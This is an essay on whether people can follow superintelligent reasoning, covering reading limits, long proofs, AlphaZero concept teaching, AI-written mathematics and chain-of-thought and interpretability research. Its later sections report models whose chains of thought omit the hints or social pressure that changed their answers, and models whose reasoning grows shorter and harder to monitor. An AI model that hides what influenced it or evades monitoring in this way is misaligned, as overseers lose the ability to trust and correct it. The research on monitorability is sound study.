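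The other way is to break a task into steps. Halford and his colleagues use a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? It's hard to do in your head because none of the phrases means much without the rest, but it's easy on paper. If today is *t*, then *t* − 2 + 5 is Friday. So *t* + 3 is Friday, today is Tuesday, and tomorrow is Wednesday. The notation keeps the whole problem on the page while you work on one small part of it, and it lets you replace −2 + 5 with 3 without thinking about days.

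Halford and his colleagues point out that planning the steps of a task requires understanding how its parts are related, so a person who can't do that will need to be taught the steps. This is fairly encouraging for people who want to follow a superintelligence, because the machine could do the planning and they would only need to follow it, just as people learn long division without being able to invent it. But they might still not understand the reasoning, since a student can carry out long division perfectly without knowing why it works.

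### Reading more slowly than machines write

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI model on one problem, and each copy writes 50 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word. If a token averages 0.75 words, the copies together write 37,500 words a second.

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Marc Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that the average adult silently reads English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, keeping up with the 1,000 copies would take almost 9,500 people reading nonstop. One person reading as a full-time job would need nearly five years to read what the copies wrote in one hour.

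Speed reading wouldn't help much. Brysbaert cites a review that found it impossible to read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding, and even at that rate it would take 2,250 readers to keep up. Part of the reason is that the eyes take in seven or eight letters each time they stop, and they stop four or five times a second, which works out at roughly 280 words a minute. But Brysbaert also finds that people read about as fast as they can follow speeded-up speech, which suggests that the bottleneck is understanding language. If so, a device that sent words straight into the brain would also need to speed up comprehension.

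Much of the text would be repetition and dead ends, and someone who wants to know why a conclusion holds needs only the parts that led to it. However, people couldn't find those parts by reading. Random samples would reveal common faults but miss rare ones. The copies write about 3.24 billion words a day and one person could read about 114,000 of them in eight hours, so the chance of coming across one particular misleading passage would be about 1 in 28,000.

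An enhancement that doubled everyone's reading speed would halve the number of readers needed. The company could cancel that gain by running 2,000 copies.

### Proofs too long to read

Mathematicians had to deal with overly long proofs well before AI systems wrote any. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which are a little like prime numbers. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles. Brysbaert's average reader could read that many pages in seven working weeks, at 400 words a page, but specialists have spent years on parts of the proof, so reading speed gives only the minimum time. The proof's organisers announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one part was unfinished, and two mathematicians needed more than a thousand further pages to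 complete it in 2004.

The four-colour theorem is much easier to state. Four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) tells its history. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 while colouring a map of English counties, and Alfred Kempe announced the first supposed proof in 1879. Kempe imagined the smallest map that needed five colours and drew each country as a point, with lines between neighbours. Every such drawing has a point with five or fewer neighbours. If you remove that point, four colours are enough for the rest, because the map was the smallest that needed five. Kempe claimed you could then always rearrange the colours so that the missing point could go back in without a fifth. That would mean the map didn't need five colours, so no such map could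 exist.

Eleven years later, Percy Heawood noticed that the rearrangement could fail when the point had five neighbours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken made the strategy work in 1976 by replacing Kempe's six cases with 1,482 larger arrangements of points and using a computer to check each one. In 1997 another team reduced the number to 633.

So anyone can understand the strategy, but the only reason the proof gives for why all the arrangements work is that the computer checked them. Carsten Thomassen, one of the mathematicians who published another computer proof in March 2026, still wants one "without the use of a computer". His team's proof uses 8,202 arrangements, about 13 times as many as the 1997 proof. A longer proof like this is harder to read but can teach mathematicians more. Quanta Magazine reports that it revealed structure in parts of these drawings that earlier proofs had ignored.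 It also gave a much faster way to colour a map. For *n* countries, the number of steps grows like *n* log *n* instead of *n*², so a map with a million countries would take very roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, produced a proof that is far too long for anybody to read. It shows that you can't divide the whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. According to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), the numbers up to 7,824 can be divided this way, but the numbers up to 7,825 can't. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof fills almost 200 terabytes. If every byte were a letter or a space, a person reading day and night would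 need about 270,000 years to finish it.

### Whether a proof has to be surveyable

A proof is surveyable if a competent person can take it in and check it from beginning to end. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour proof wasn't surveyable, and that mathematicians who accepted it had changed what they meant by a proof. He saw running the computer as an experiment whose result filled a gap in a traditional argument. People who accept the theorem have to trust that the machine worked. The mathematician Ellen Gethner told Quanta Magazine that sceptics worried a power surge could have made it miss the one arrangement that mattered.

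Secco and Pereira (2017) connect the dispute with Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments. Roughly, an experiment shows what happened, and a proof shows what has to happen. They think some of the supposed problems with the theorem disappear if one applies the distinction differently.

Tymoczko's critics replied that, by his reasoning, much of ordinary mathematics depends on experience too. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper relies on their own attention, and a mathematician who uses the classification of finite simple groups has to trust the work of a hundred colleagues. The critics seem to be right about certainty, since Kempe's proof was short and people could check every step, yet mathematicians took 11 years to find the mistake.

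Computers can also check very long proofs rigorously. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a formally verified program checked a version of the Pythagorean triples proof with a million cases. Checking the cases took 2,608 days of computing, and confirming that they covered every possibility took 12 minutes. The result still depends on the researchers having translated the question into logic correctly, but people can check the translation themselves. It uses a true-or-false variable for each number to show which of two groups the number is in. For 3, 4 and 5, one condition rules out all three being in the first group, and another rules out all three being in the second. Every other triple gets the same two conditions.

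None of this explains why the division fails at 7,825 rather than at another number, and it doesn't obviously help with a different equation. People have checked the result thoroughly without understanding it, which is often acceptable in mathematics. But nobody can translate a plan for reforming a health service into a million cases and have a program confirm that it will work, so people who want to judge the plan need another way to deal with its length.

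### A tree of summaries

Suppose a superintelligence justifies such a plan in a million pages of 400 words each. Reading them all would take one person about 14 years of full-time work. The superintelligence could also write a one-page summary of every ten pages, then a one-page summary of every ten summaries, and so on, reaching a single page after six levels. A reader who doubts a claim on that page could follow it down through one page at each level to the original, reading only seven pages.

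A reader can trace a claim to its source by reading seven pages, but checking whether the summaries are fair means reading all ten pages beneath each summary on the branch. That makes 61 pages in total, which take less than two hours to read. This check will find a summary that contradicts its sources, or a confident claim with no support. Random checks work well if such faults are common. If one summary in a hundred is misleading, a reader who checks 300 of them has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if only one of the 111,111 summaries is misleading, the chance falls to about 1 in 370.

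Some flaws don't appear on any single branch. Suppose one page recommends a drug that the liver has to break down, and another, half a million pages later, recommends a drug that stops the liver from doing so. Both pages could be correct and well supported, and every summary above them could be fair. The danger arises only when the same patient takes both drugs. If you choose two pages at random, nine times out of ten the only summary that covers both is the one at the top. A remark about liver enzymes probably won't survive the five rounds of summarising needed to reach it.

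Halford and his colleagues use a much smaller example to explain why this happens. John plays tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark plays soccer at the park. You can split these facts into two lists, one of who plays what and another of where people play each game, and recombine them without losing anything. Now add that Mark also plays soccer at the school. Both lists are still accurate, but combining them wrongly implies that John plays soccer at the school. Where someone plays now depends on the person and the game together, and neither list records that.

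A tree of summaries therefore works best for reasoning that divides into independent parts. The Pythagorean triples proof is an example, because each case can be checked separately and a program can confirm that no case is missing. A plan for a health service mostly can't be divided this way, because its parts affect each other. A reader could ask the machine which distant pages are connected, but a million pages make about 500 billion pairs, too many to check, so the reader would have to trust the machine's selection.

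More memory would help, but only to a degree. Someone who could take in a hundred pages as well as other people take in ten would need three levels of summary instead of six. The remark about liver enzymes would then have to remain through two rounds of summarising before it appeared in the same summary as the other drug, and the reader would still have to notice that the two were connected.

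## What people have learned from machines that surpass them

Machines have been far better than people at chess and Go for years, and in 2026 they began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. These cases provide some evidence about how much people can learn from a machine that outperforms them, though only in fields where it is fairly easy to tell who is right.

The most direct test used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between what its neural network had learned and the concepts human players use. So a machine that learns without people doesn't always develop completely alien abstractions, at least in chess. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) examined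 whether AlphaZero also had concepts that people lack, and whether people could learn them.

### Finding a concept that has no name

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search that plays out possible continuations. Each layer of the network represents the position as a list of numbers called activations. Schut and her colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a measure of how strongly the concept is present.

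To find the weights, they compared the plan AlphaZero chose with one its search had rated worse. If the chosen plan involves pursuing a concept, the concept should score at least as high at each step as it does at the same step of the worse plan. This means *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step, where *v* is the weights and *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations for the better and worse plans. If the plan involves avoiding a concept, the inequality is reversed.

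Many sets of weights can meet these conditions, so the researchers looked for the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which makes most of the weights zero. Suppose there were only three activations, with values 2, 5 and 1 in the good plan and 2, 3 and 4 in the bad one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 give scores of 5 and 3, so the second activation is enough to tell the plans apart. The problem is also convex, meaning that any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall, so a computer can find it reliably.

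The researchers looked for new concepts where they seemed likely to find them. They used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move. They also concentrated on layers of the network where AlphaZero's own games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games. In one such layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games.

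Most of the candidate concepts were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, to see whether it learned more than it did from training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

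The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from activation patterns typical of human games, and then from the same number typical of AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every thousand candidates, 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 would survive both.

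The study can show that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, but not how much, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that the researchers had selected for being easy to teach. The 97.6 per cent figure isn't the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that people can't learn, since some candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, and the student in the test was a neural network.

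### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles, usually four for each of three concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The later journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives these results:

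| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gave the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44 per cent, which is 7 out of 16.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, provoking Black to push a pawn to drive it away, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The purpose of the detour becomes clear a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count trades nine points for six. White ends up better because the pawn move has exposed Black's king, and would be losing if the pawn had stayed where it was.

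Anyone who plays chess can follow that explanation, but the concept behind it is harder to state. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a pawn sacrifice on the other side of the board, and Schut and her colleagues concede that the connection between the two may not be immediately clear. Even so, the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two of four new ones. If that improvement was real learning, a person can use a concept that nobody has put into words.

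Across all four players, the score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51, but this result calls for caution. If the puzzles were equally hard and independent, luck alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in fifty. However, the players were given different puzzles before and after. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, so neither batch should be harder on average, but with a dozen puzzles per player, one batch could easily be harder by chance.

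An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster could lose a point for a different but reasonable idea, or gain one by choosing the right move for the wrong reason. The grandmasters' written comments suggest that they did appreciate AlphaZero's plans. One called an idea useful but "not natural".

The biggest weakness is the lack of a comparison group. The researchers checked whether their neural-network student learned more from a concept's own positions than from random ones, but the main text reports no such check for the grandmasters. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but they think players at this level are less susceptible because they already search for unusual ideas.

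The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and her colleagues suggest that some concepts may be less teachable, that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that players may have overthought them. About four puzzles per concept before and after are too few to tell which explanation is right. If a world champion failed to learn a concept in a few hours, the results can't show whether it might take a week of study or is permanently out of reach.

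### Go players after AlphaGo

There is much more evidence from Go, though it is less direct. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo calculated that a human would play its most famous move one time in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Programs of similar strength soon became available to the public.

*Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players, reports a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of professional Go players' moves had been fairly stable until a free program of this type appeared in early 2017. It then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it settled about two percentage points above where it had been. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. In another study, Go players serving in the Korean army, who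 had no access to the program, didn't improve significantly, while their peers outside did. The soldiers are a rough comparison group, which the chess study lacked, so the programs probably caused the improvement.

But the players may have improved by memorising moves. Since 2017, human moves have matched the programs' choices much more often, and *Hybrid social learning* suggests that people may be copying them. Shin and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence that players did more than imitate. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that they found a remarkable increase in new opening ideas in human games between 2018 and 2021, along with better moves. It also reports that more novel play went together with better decisions. However, a player may have memorised a move from a program even if the move is new to human Go. A better test would use only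 positions that neither player could have prepared.

Better teaching has improved human play, but people remain far behind the machines. No human Go player has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, reached 5,185. Under the standard Elo formula, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, a person rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

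It is also unclear how far this applies outside games. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games "a rare example" of machine-discovered strategies shaping how people solve problems. A player who adopts a machine's idea finds out within hours whether it works and can try it again the next day.

### When the human partner stopped helping

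For a while, the best chess came from teams of people and computers, called centaurs, as the computational biologist Matthew Carter recounts in *The Legibility Problem*. When Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the score was three and a half games to two and a half, so the two were still close. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers.

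This didn't last. By 2017, AlphaZero had learned chess from scratch in under four hours, and Carter writes that afterwards "a human partner added nothing". He cites no match results, but the claim fits the rest of the history. The World Computer Chess Championship ended in 2024 because its organisers thought making the programs stronger had "no real research value".

If Carter is right, chess is an example of what sceptics of merging predict. A person could contribute to the joint decision only while the machine still had weaknesses the person could spot, and that period lasted perhaps 20 years.

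Yet people can keep learning from machines after they have stopped contributing to the machines' decisions. Carter says that today's top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation because they study with engines, even though they often can't say why an engine prefers a move. The human in a centaur team was there to improve its moves, but someone who wants to understand a superintelligence might only need to be good at learning from it. That would probably not be enough if the person also had to correct the machine.

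### A certain proof that taught little

In September 2026, mathematicians had a similar experience with a proof. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations every day to describe how fluids flow, but for roughly 90 years nobody had been able to settle whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had proved that such a flow can break down by developing a singularity in finite time.

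According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced around 130 billion tokens. An average reader would need about 3,400 years of full-time work to read them. But the finished proof is only 166 pages, and an average reader could read that many pages of prose in an afternoon.

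Mathematicians still found the proof very difficult. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how its ideas fit together. Even so, few mathematicians think the proof is wrong.

They trust it because OpenAI also published a version in Lean, where the author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. The code compiles only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. OpenAI's code compiled, so the argument has no gaps, however badly the 166 pages are written.

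This is how a proof can be certain without anyone understanding it. If a proof contained one brilliant idea and ten thousand lines of routine algebra, Lean would check them all in the same way. It can verify the proof without identifying the idea or answering any of Gómez-Serrano's questions. A mathematician who wants to solve a different problem about fluids needs those answers, because only the idea is likely to help with the new problem.

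As with the Pythagorean triples proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, and here they need to know the subject. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a square, because there are no such primes and so no exceptions.

The Navier–Stokes proof is hard to follow, as far as anyone can tell, because it is poorly explained, and it probably doesn't show that people can't follow reasoning this advanced. Human mathematicians were already close to a solution when OpenAI started, so the concepts involved can't be very far beyond them. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the problem with AI tools, and Buckmaster rushed out their preliminary results after the announcement. He isn't happy with how those are written either, but he says that "at least the introduction has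 all the key ideas". Gómez-Serrano thinks OpenAI's proof could also help the field after "some serious re-writing". Better writing can fix poor explanation, while cognitive enhancement might only make it easier to tolerate.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

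One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of the function's important zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The manuscript claims to prove that none has a real part above 7/8, which is much weaker but would still be a huge advance. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal".

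The manuscripts can be hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a solution to one of his favourite problems among them. The colleague said that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, researchers who spoke to The Verge found nonsensical explanations, and some results that other people had already proved.

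Tom's Hardware reports that only about 300 of the results have formal proofs. OpenAI acknowledges that the rest may contain errors, and some did. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more. Lean catches sign errors, so when a result has no formal proof, a badly written paper leaves readers unsure whether the theorem is true.

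If one specialist needed a month to check each manuscript by hand, the whole collection would take 60 years of work, and the model could presumably produce another collection long before then. Unlike with Navier–Stokes, rewriting each paper well wouldn't be enough, because there are so many of them. Mathematicians would have to choose which results to understand and rely on formal proofs, if there are any, for the rest.

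Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter in September warning that the rush to solve problems threatened to undermine the purpose of mathematics. People who work on a hard problem for years often invent methods that matter more than the answer. If a machine supplies the answer first, fewer people may try. But a known answer can also help mathematicians by telling them which side of a question to try to prove. They can still look for a better proof, too, as they have been doing with the four-colour theorem for 50 years.

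### The legibility problem

Carter expects the same thing to happen throughout science. He calls it the legibility problem, the risk that AI systems will produce scientific knowledge in a form that people can't understand. He distinguishes this from interpretability because he is concerned with whether people will understand the systems' output, even if they never see what goes on inside.

Carter gives two main reasons for expecting trouble. Following the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, he argues that science sometimes replaces its basic concepts, as it did when doctors accepted that microbes cause disease. Such changes used to take generations, but AI systems could make them in years or months. His second reason is that AI systems may increasingly write for each other. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, some agents stopped using English. Carter admits that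 Moltbook was much closer to junk than to science, so it is weak evidence about what research systems would do.

In the worst case, he thinks, human scientists would become something like archaeologists, digging through discoveries they hadn't made. Because "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed", valuable results could be lost in a mass of output that no institution could process.

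That last claim is too strong, as Carter's own example shows. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin, though scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Doctors prescribe it because trials and long experience show that it helps. Carter replies that metformin came out of a long chain of human experiments, but a trial would work just as well on a drug whose origins nobody understood. It seems at least as likely that people will use discoveries they can't interpret, the way chess players already use engine moves. They would, however, lack a way to predict when a discovery will stop working or, in the case of a drug, which patients it will harm.

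Carter proposes building an "infrastructure for legibility" rather than slowing AI research. It would include new public archives where people could question AI-generated findings, and AI systems designed to explain discoveries instead of making them. These would form a "translation layer" between human and machine science. He also wants researchers to study communities of AI scientists to see where the machines' concepts are moving away from human ones.

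OpenAI's October release was a small trial of the first part of Carter's plan. The company put the manuscripts in a public archive with rules for revisions and citations, and added summaries of some of the model's reasoning. Experts still couldn't follow some of the papers. An archive can help people find and correct results, as the quick withdrawals show, but it doesn't explain them. Most of the plan therefore depends on the systems that explain the results.

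The AlphaZero study is about the closest anyone has come to testing whether a machine can explain its superhuman reasoning to people. It taught by example instead of through a common language, and it had three advantages that most of science lacks: students who were among the best chess players in the world, concepts selected for being teachable, and puzzles with known answers to show whether the lesson had worked. A system that explained a new theory of cancer in English would have none of these by default. Even in mathematics, the proof assistant Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that a plain-language account of the proof gives the real reason why.

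## Explaining a machine's reasoning to people as they are

Developers could try to make a superintelligent machine's reasoning understandable to unenhanced people. People could read what the machine writes while it works, researchers could examine its internals and label what they find, or another AI system could explain its reasoning. Each of these methods works to some extent on today's models, but people can't always tell when one has failed.

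### Reading the chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called the chain of thought. People can read it partly because the models learned to write from human text. On hard problems, the models need this text to reason, because a standard model has a fixed number of layers and can do only so much computation before it produces the next word. To reason for longer, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, as people do with long multiplication on paper. On an easy problem, it may reach an answer internally and write a plausible justification afterwards.

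Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, scored models' chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the reasoning contains all the steps that person would need to reach the same answer. An AI rater graded the reasoning of five models on difficult benchmark questions. The models' average scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and from 95.3% to 99.4% for coverage. No chain of thought scored below 2 for legibility, and the weaker ones lost marks mostly for being circular or convoluted.

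These scores are very high, but the test conditions were fairly favorable. The test used only questions that the models answered correctly, and people had written those questions and already knew the answers. Also, both scores measure whether a reader could follow the reasoning, but someone can follow every step without understanding the result, as with the odd-number proof.

A legible chain of thought may also give the wrong reason for an answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They can't compare the text directly with the model's internal reasoning, because nobody can read that in full, so they often test faithfulness with hints. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. The researchers ask again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is C, and the model switches to C. If its chain of thought contains only chemical arguments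 for C, it has left out the reason for the change. A reader who believed those arguments were the reason would wrongly expect the model to answer C without the hint too.

Models vary widely on such tests. *TRACE* (2026) reports Chen and colleagues' finding that reasoning models revealed the hints they had used less than half the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) covers 12 models and 41,832 runs, in which the rate of faithful answers ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent depending on the model. Models were especially likely to leave out social pressure, with a rate of 53.9 per cent when the hint appealed to the tendency to agree with the user. A rougher count, based on keywords, suggests that the models' working notes acknowledged hints about 87.5 per cent of the time, much more often than their answers to users did. An explanation written for people can therefore omit an influence that appears in the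 model's notes.

But an incomplete explanation can still be useful. Mayne and colleagues evaluated 18 leading models and argue that the models' explanations of themselves help predict what they will do (cited in Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Prediction is closer to a test of understanding, because the explanation has to apply to a new case.

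### When models write less

Chains of thought may be getting less informative. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new flagship model shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability is how well an observer can work out what a model did, and why, from the available evidence.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra performs a task and a second model answers a question about it, such as whether a hint influenced the answer or which steps Astra took to solve a math problem. When the second model sees only the chain of thought, it generally does worse with Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of which are empty or nearly empty. The gap narrows when Astra writes more, though it doesn't always close. In one set of health questions, a patient's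 opinion shifted Astra's answers while the chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". However, Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

According to OpenAI, Astra can also do far more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can do this way may be about ten times as long as those earlier models could manage, measured by how long a person would take.

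OpenAI ran these tests to see whether people could catch misbehaviour, but somebody who wants to understand a model's conclusion has the same problem if the reasoning behind it isn't written down. A short chain of thought isn't always a problem. Mathematicians skip steps when they write for each other, but they can usually fill them in when asked. A model will also produce an explanation on request, but it may not match the computation that led to the original answer.

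How far this will go is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used a looped transformer, a design that runs text through the same layers several times so the model can reason more for each word it writes. Several safety experts told the magazine they feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until models' reasoning was completely opaque. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the design. They also quote Google DeepMind's assessment of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, which is harder to monitor than its predecessors but whose chain of thought remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

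Even when a model writes its reasoning down, people may need help to read it. Davies and Bearman point to a recent OpenAI report on misbehaving agents, which printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' own reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes from the Astra results that developers also need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

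### Labelling what goes on inside

Interpretability researchers start from a model's activations and, as in the AlphaZero study, usually assume that a concept corresponds to a particular pattern in them. One common method, sparse dictionary learning, breaks the activations from a large collection of text into patterns, only a few of which are active at once. The patterns come without names, so a researcher or another AI system labels each one by looking at the passages where it is most active. If those passages all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the pattern is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge." The label is a guess, because the same pattern might also respond to other bridges or to San Francisco in general.

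Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the words instead. For each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, they look for the pattern that makes the model more likely to write it, now or later. To find these patterns, they calculate how a tiny change in one layer's activations would change the activations in the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. They average this effect over a thousand texts, so that what remains is the model's general tendency and not a quirk of one passage:

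*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ

Here *h*ₗ is the list of activations at layer *l*, *h*_final is the list at the last layer, and *J*ₗ is a table of numbers (a Jacobian matrix) that shows how much each activation in *h*ₗ affects each one in *h*_final. Multiplying a layer's activations by this table and then scoring every word in the usual way produces a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens.

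For example, they gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered 8. The word "spider" was in neither the question nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens partway through the computation. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. This shows that Claude used the pattern to reach its answer. If the pattern had only accompanied the reasoning, replacing it would have made no difference. In another experiment, replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China.

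Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that these word-like patterns hold only a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and found facts in passages roughly as well as before, but it could do almost no multi-step reasoning. This is encouraging for anyone trying to explain such models, because multi-step reasoning depends on the small part that researchers can most easily put into words.

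Processing outside these word-like patterns can matter too. The researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" inside Claude with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote perfect Spanish. Anthropic takes this to show that well-practised skills run automatically, without the word-like patterns. If a superintelligence's best judgements were more like a grandmaster's instinct than step-by-step reasoning, the lens might reveal very little about them.

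A list of words doesn't explain a model's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues observe that the words "spider", "legs" and "eight" show which concepts are present but not how the model connects them. When Claude read a protein's raw sequence of letters, the protein's biological function appeared in the lens. This would tell a biologist what Claude had concluded, but not which features of the sequence supported the conclusion.

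### When no human concept fits

The Jacobian lens can only name a concept using words in the model's vocabulary. Even "prompt injection", the term for malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads, appears as two separate words, and the researcher has to realise that they belong together. A concept that no human language has a word for would appear as several loosely related words, or not at all.

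Gurnee and colleagues say they can't make sense of some of their results. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or real content that they failed to recognise. So the lens can't yet show whether a model has concepts that people lack.

One option is to leave such a pattern unnamed and teach it through examples, as researchers did with AlphaZero's chess concepts. Another is to train an AI system to describe activations in whole sentences. In one version, a network writes a description of a set of activations, and a second network tries to rebuild them from the description alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must contain the information, but its words may not have their ordinary meanings. The two networks could come to use "harbour" for something that has nothing to do with ships, and the reconstruction would work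 just as well. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such methods can convey more than theirs but require more resources and may produce descriptions with no basis in the activations.

Some people who value interpretability still doubt that it will ever be reliable enough to establish that a superintelligence is safe. A network can spread one feature over many neurons and use the same neurons for many features, so the available tools miss some features and misdescribe others. Researchers also have no known correct explanation to check theirs against. Models seem to have a vast number of half-learned rules and special cases alongside any tidy structure. Above all, proving that something is absent is very hard. Even if researchers had explained 99 per cent of a model's behaviour, the reasoning they were worried about could still be in the other 1 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that watching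 the word-like patterns would catch every dangerous plan.

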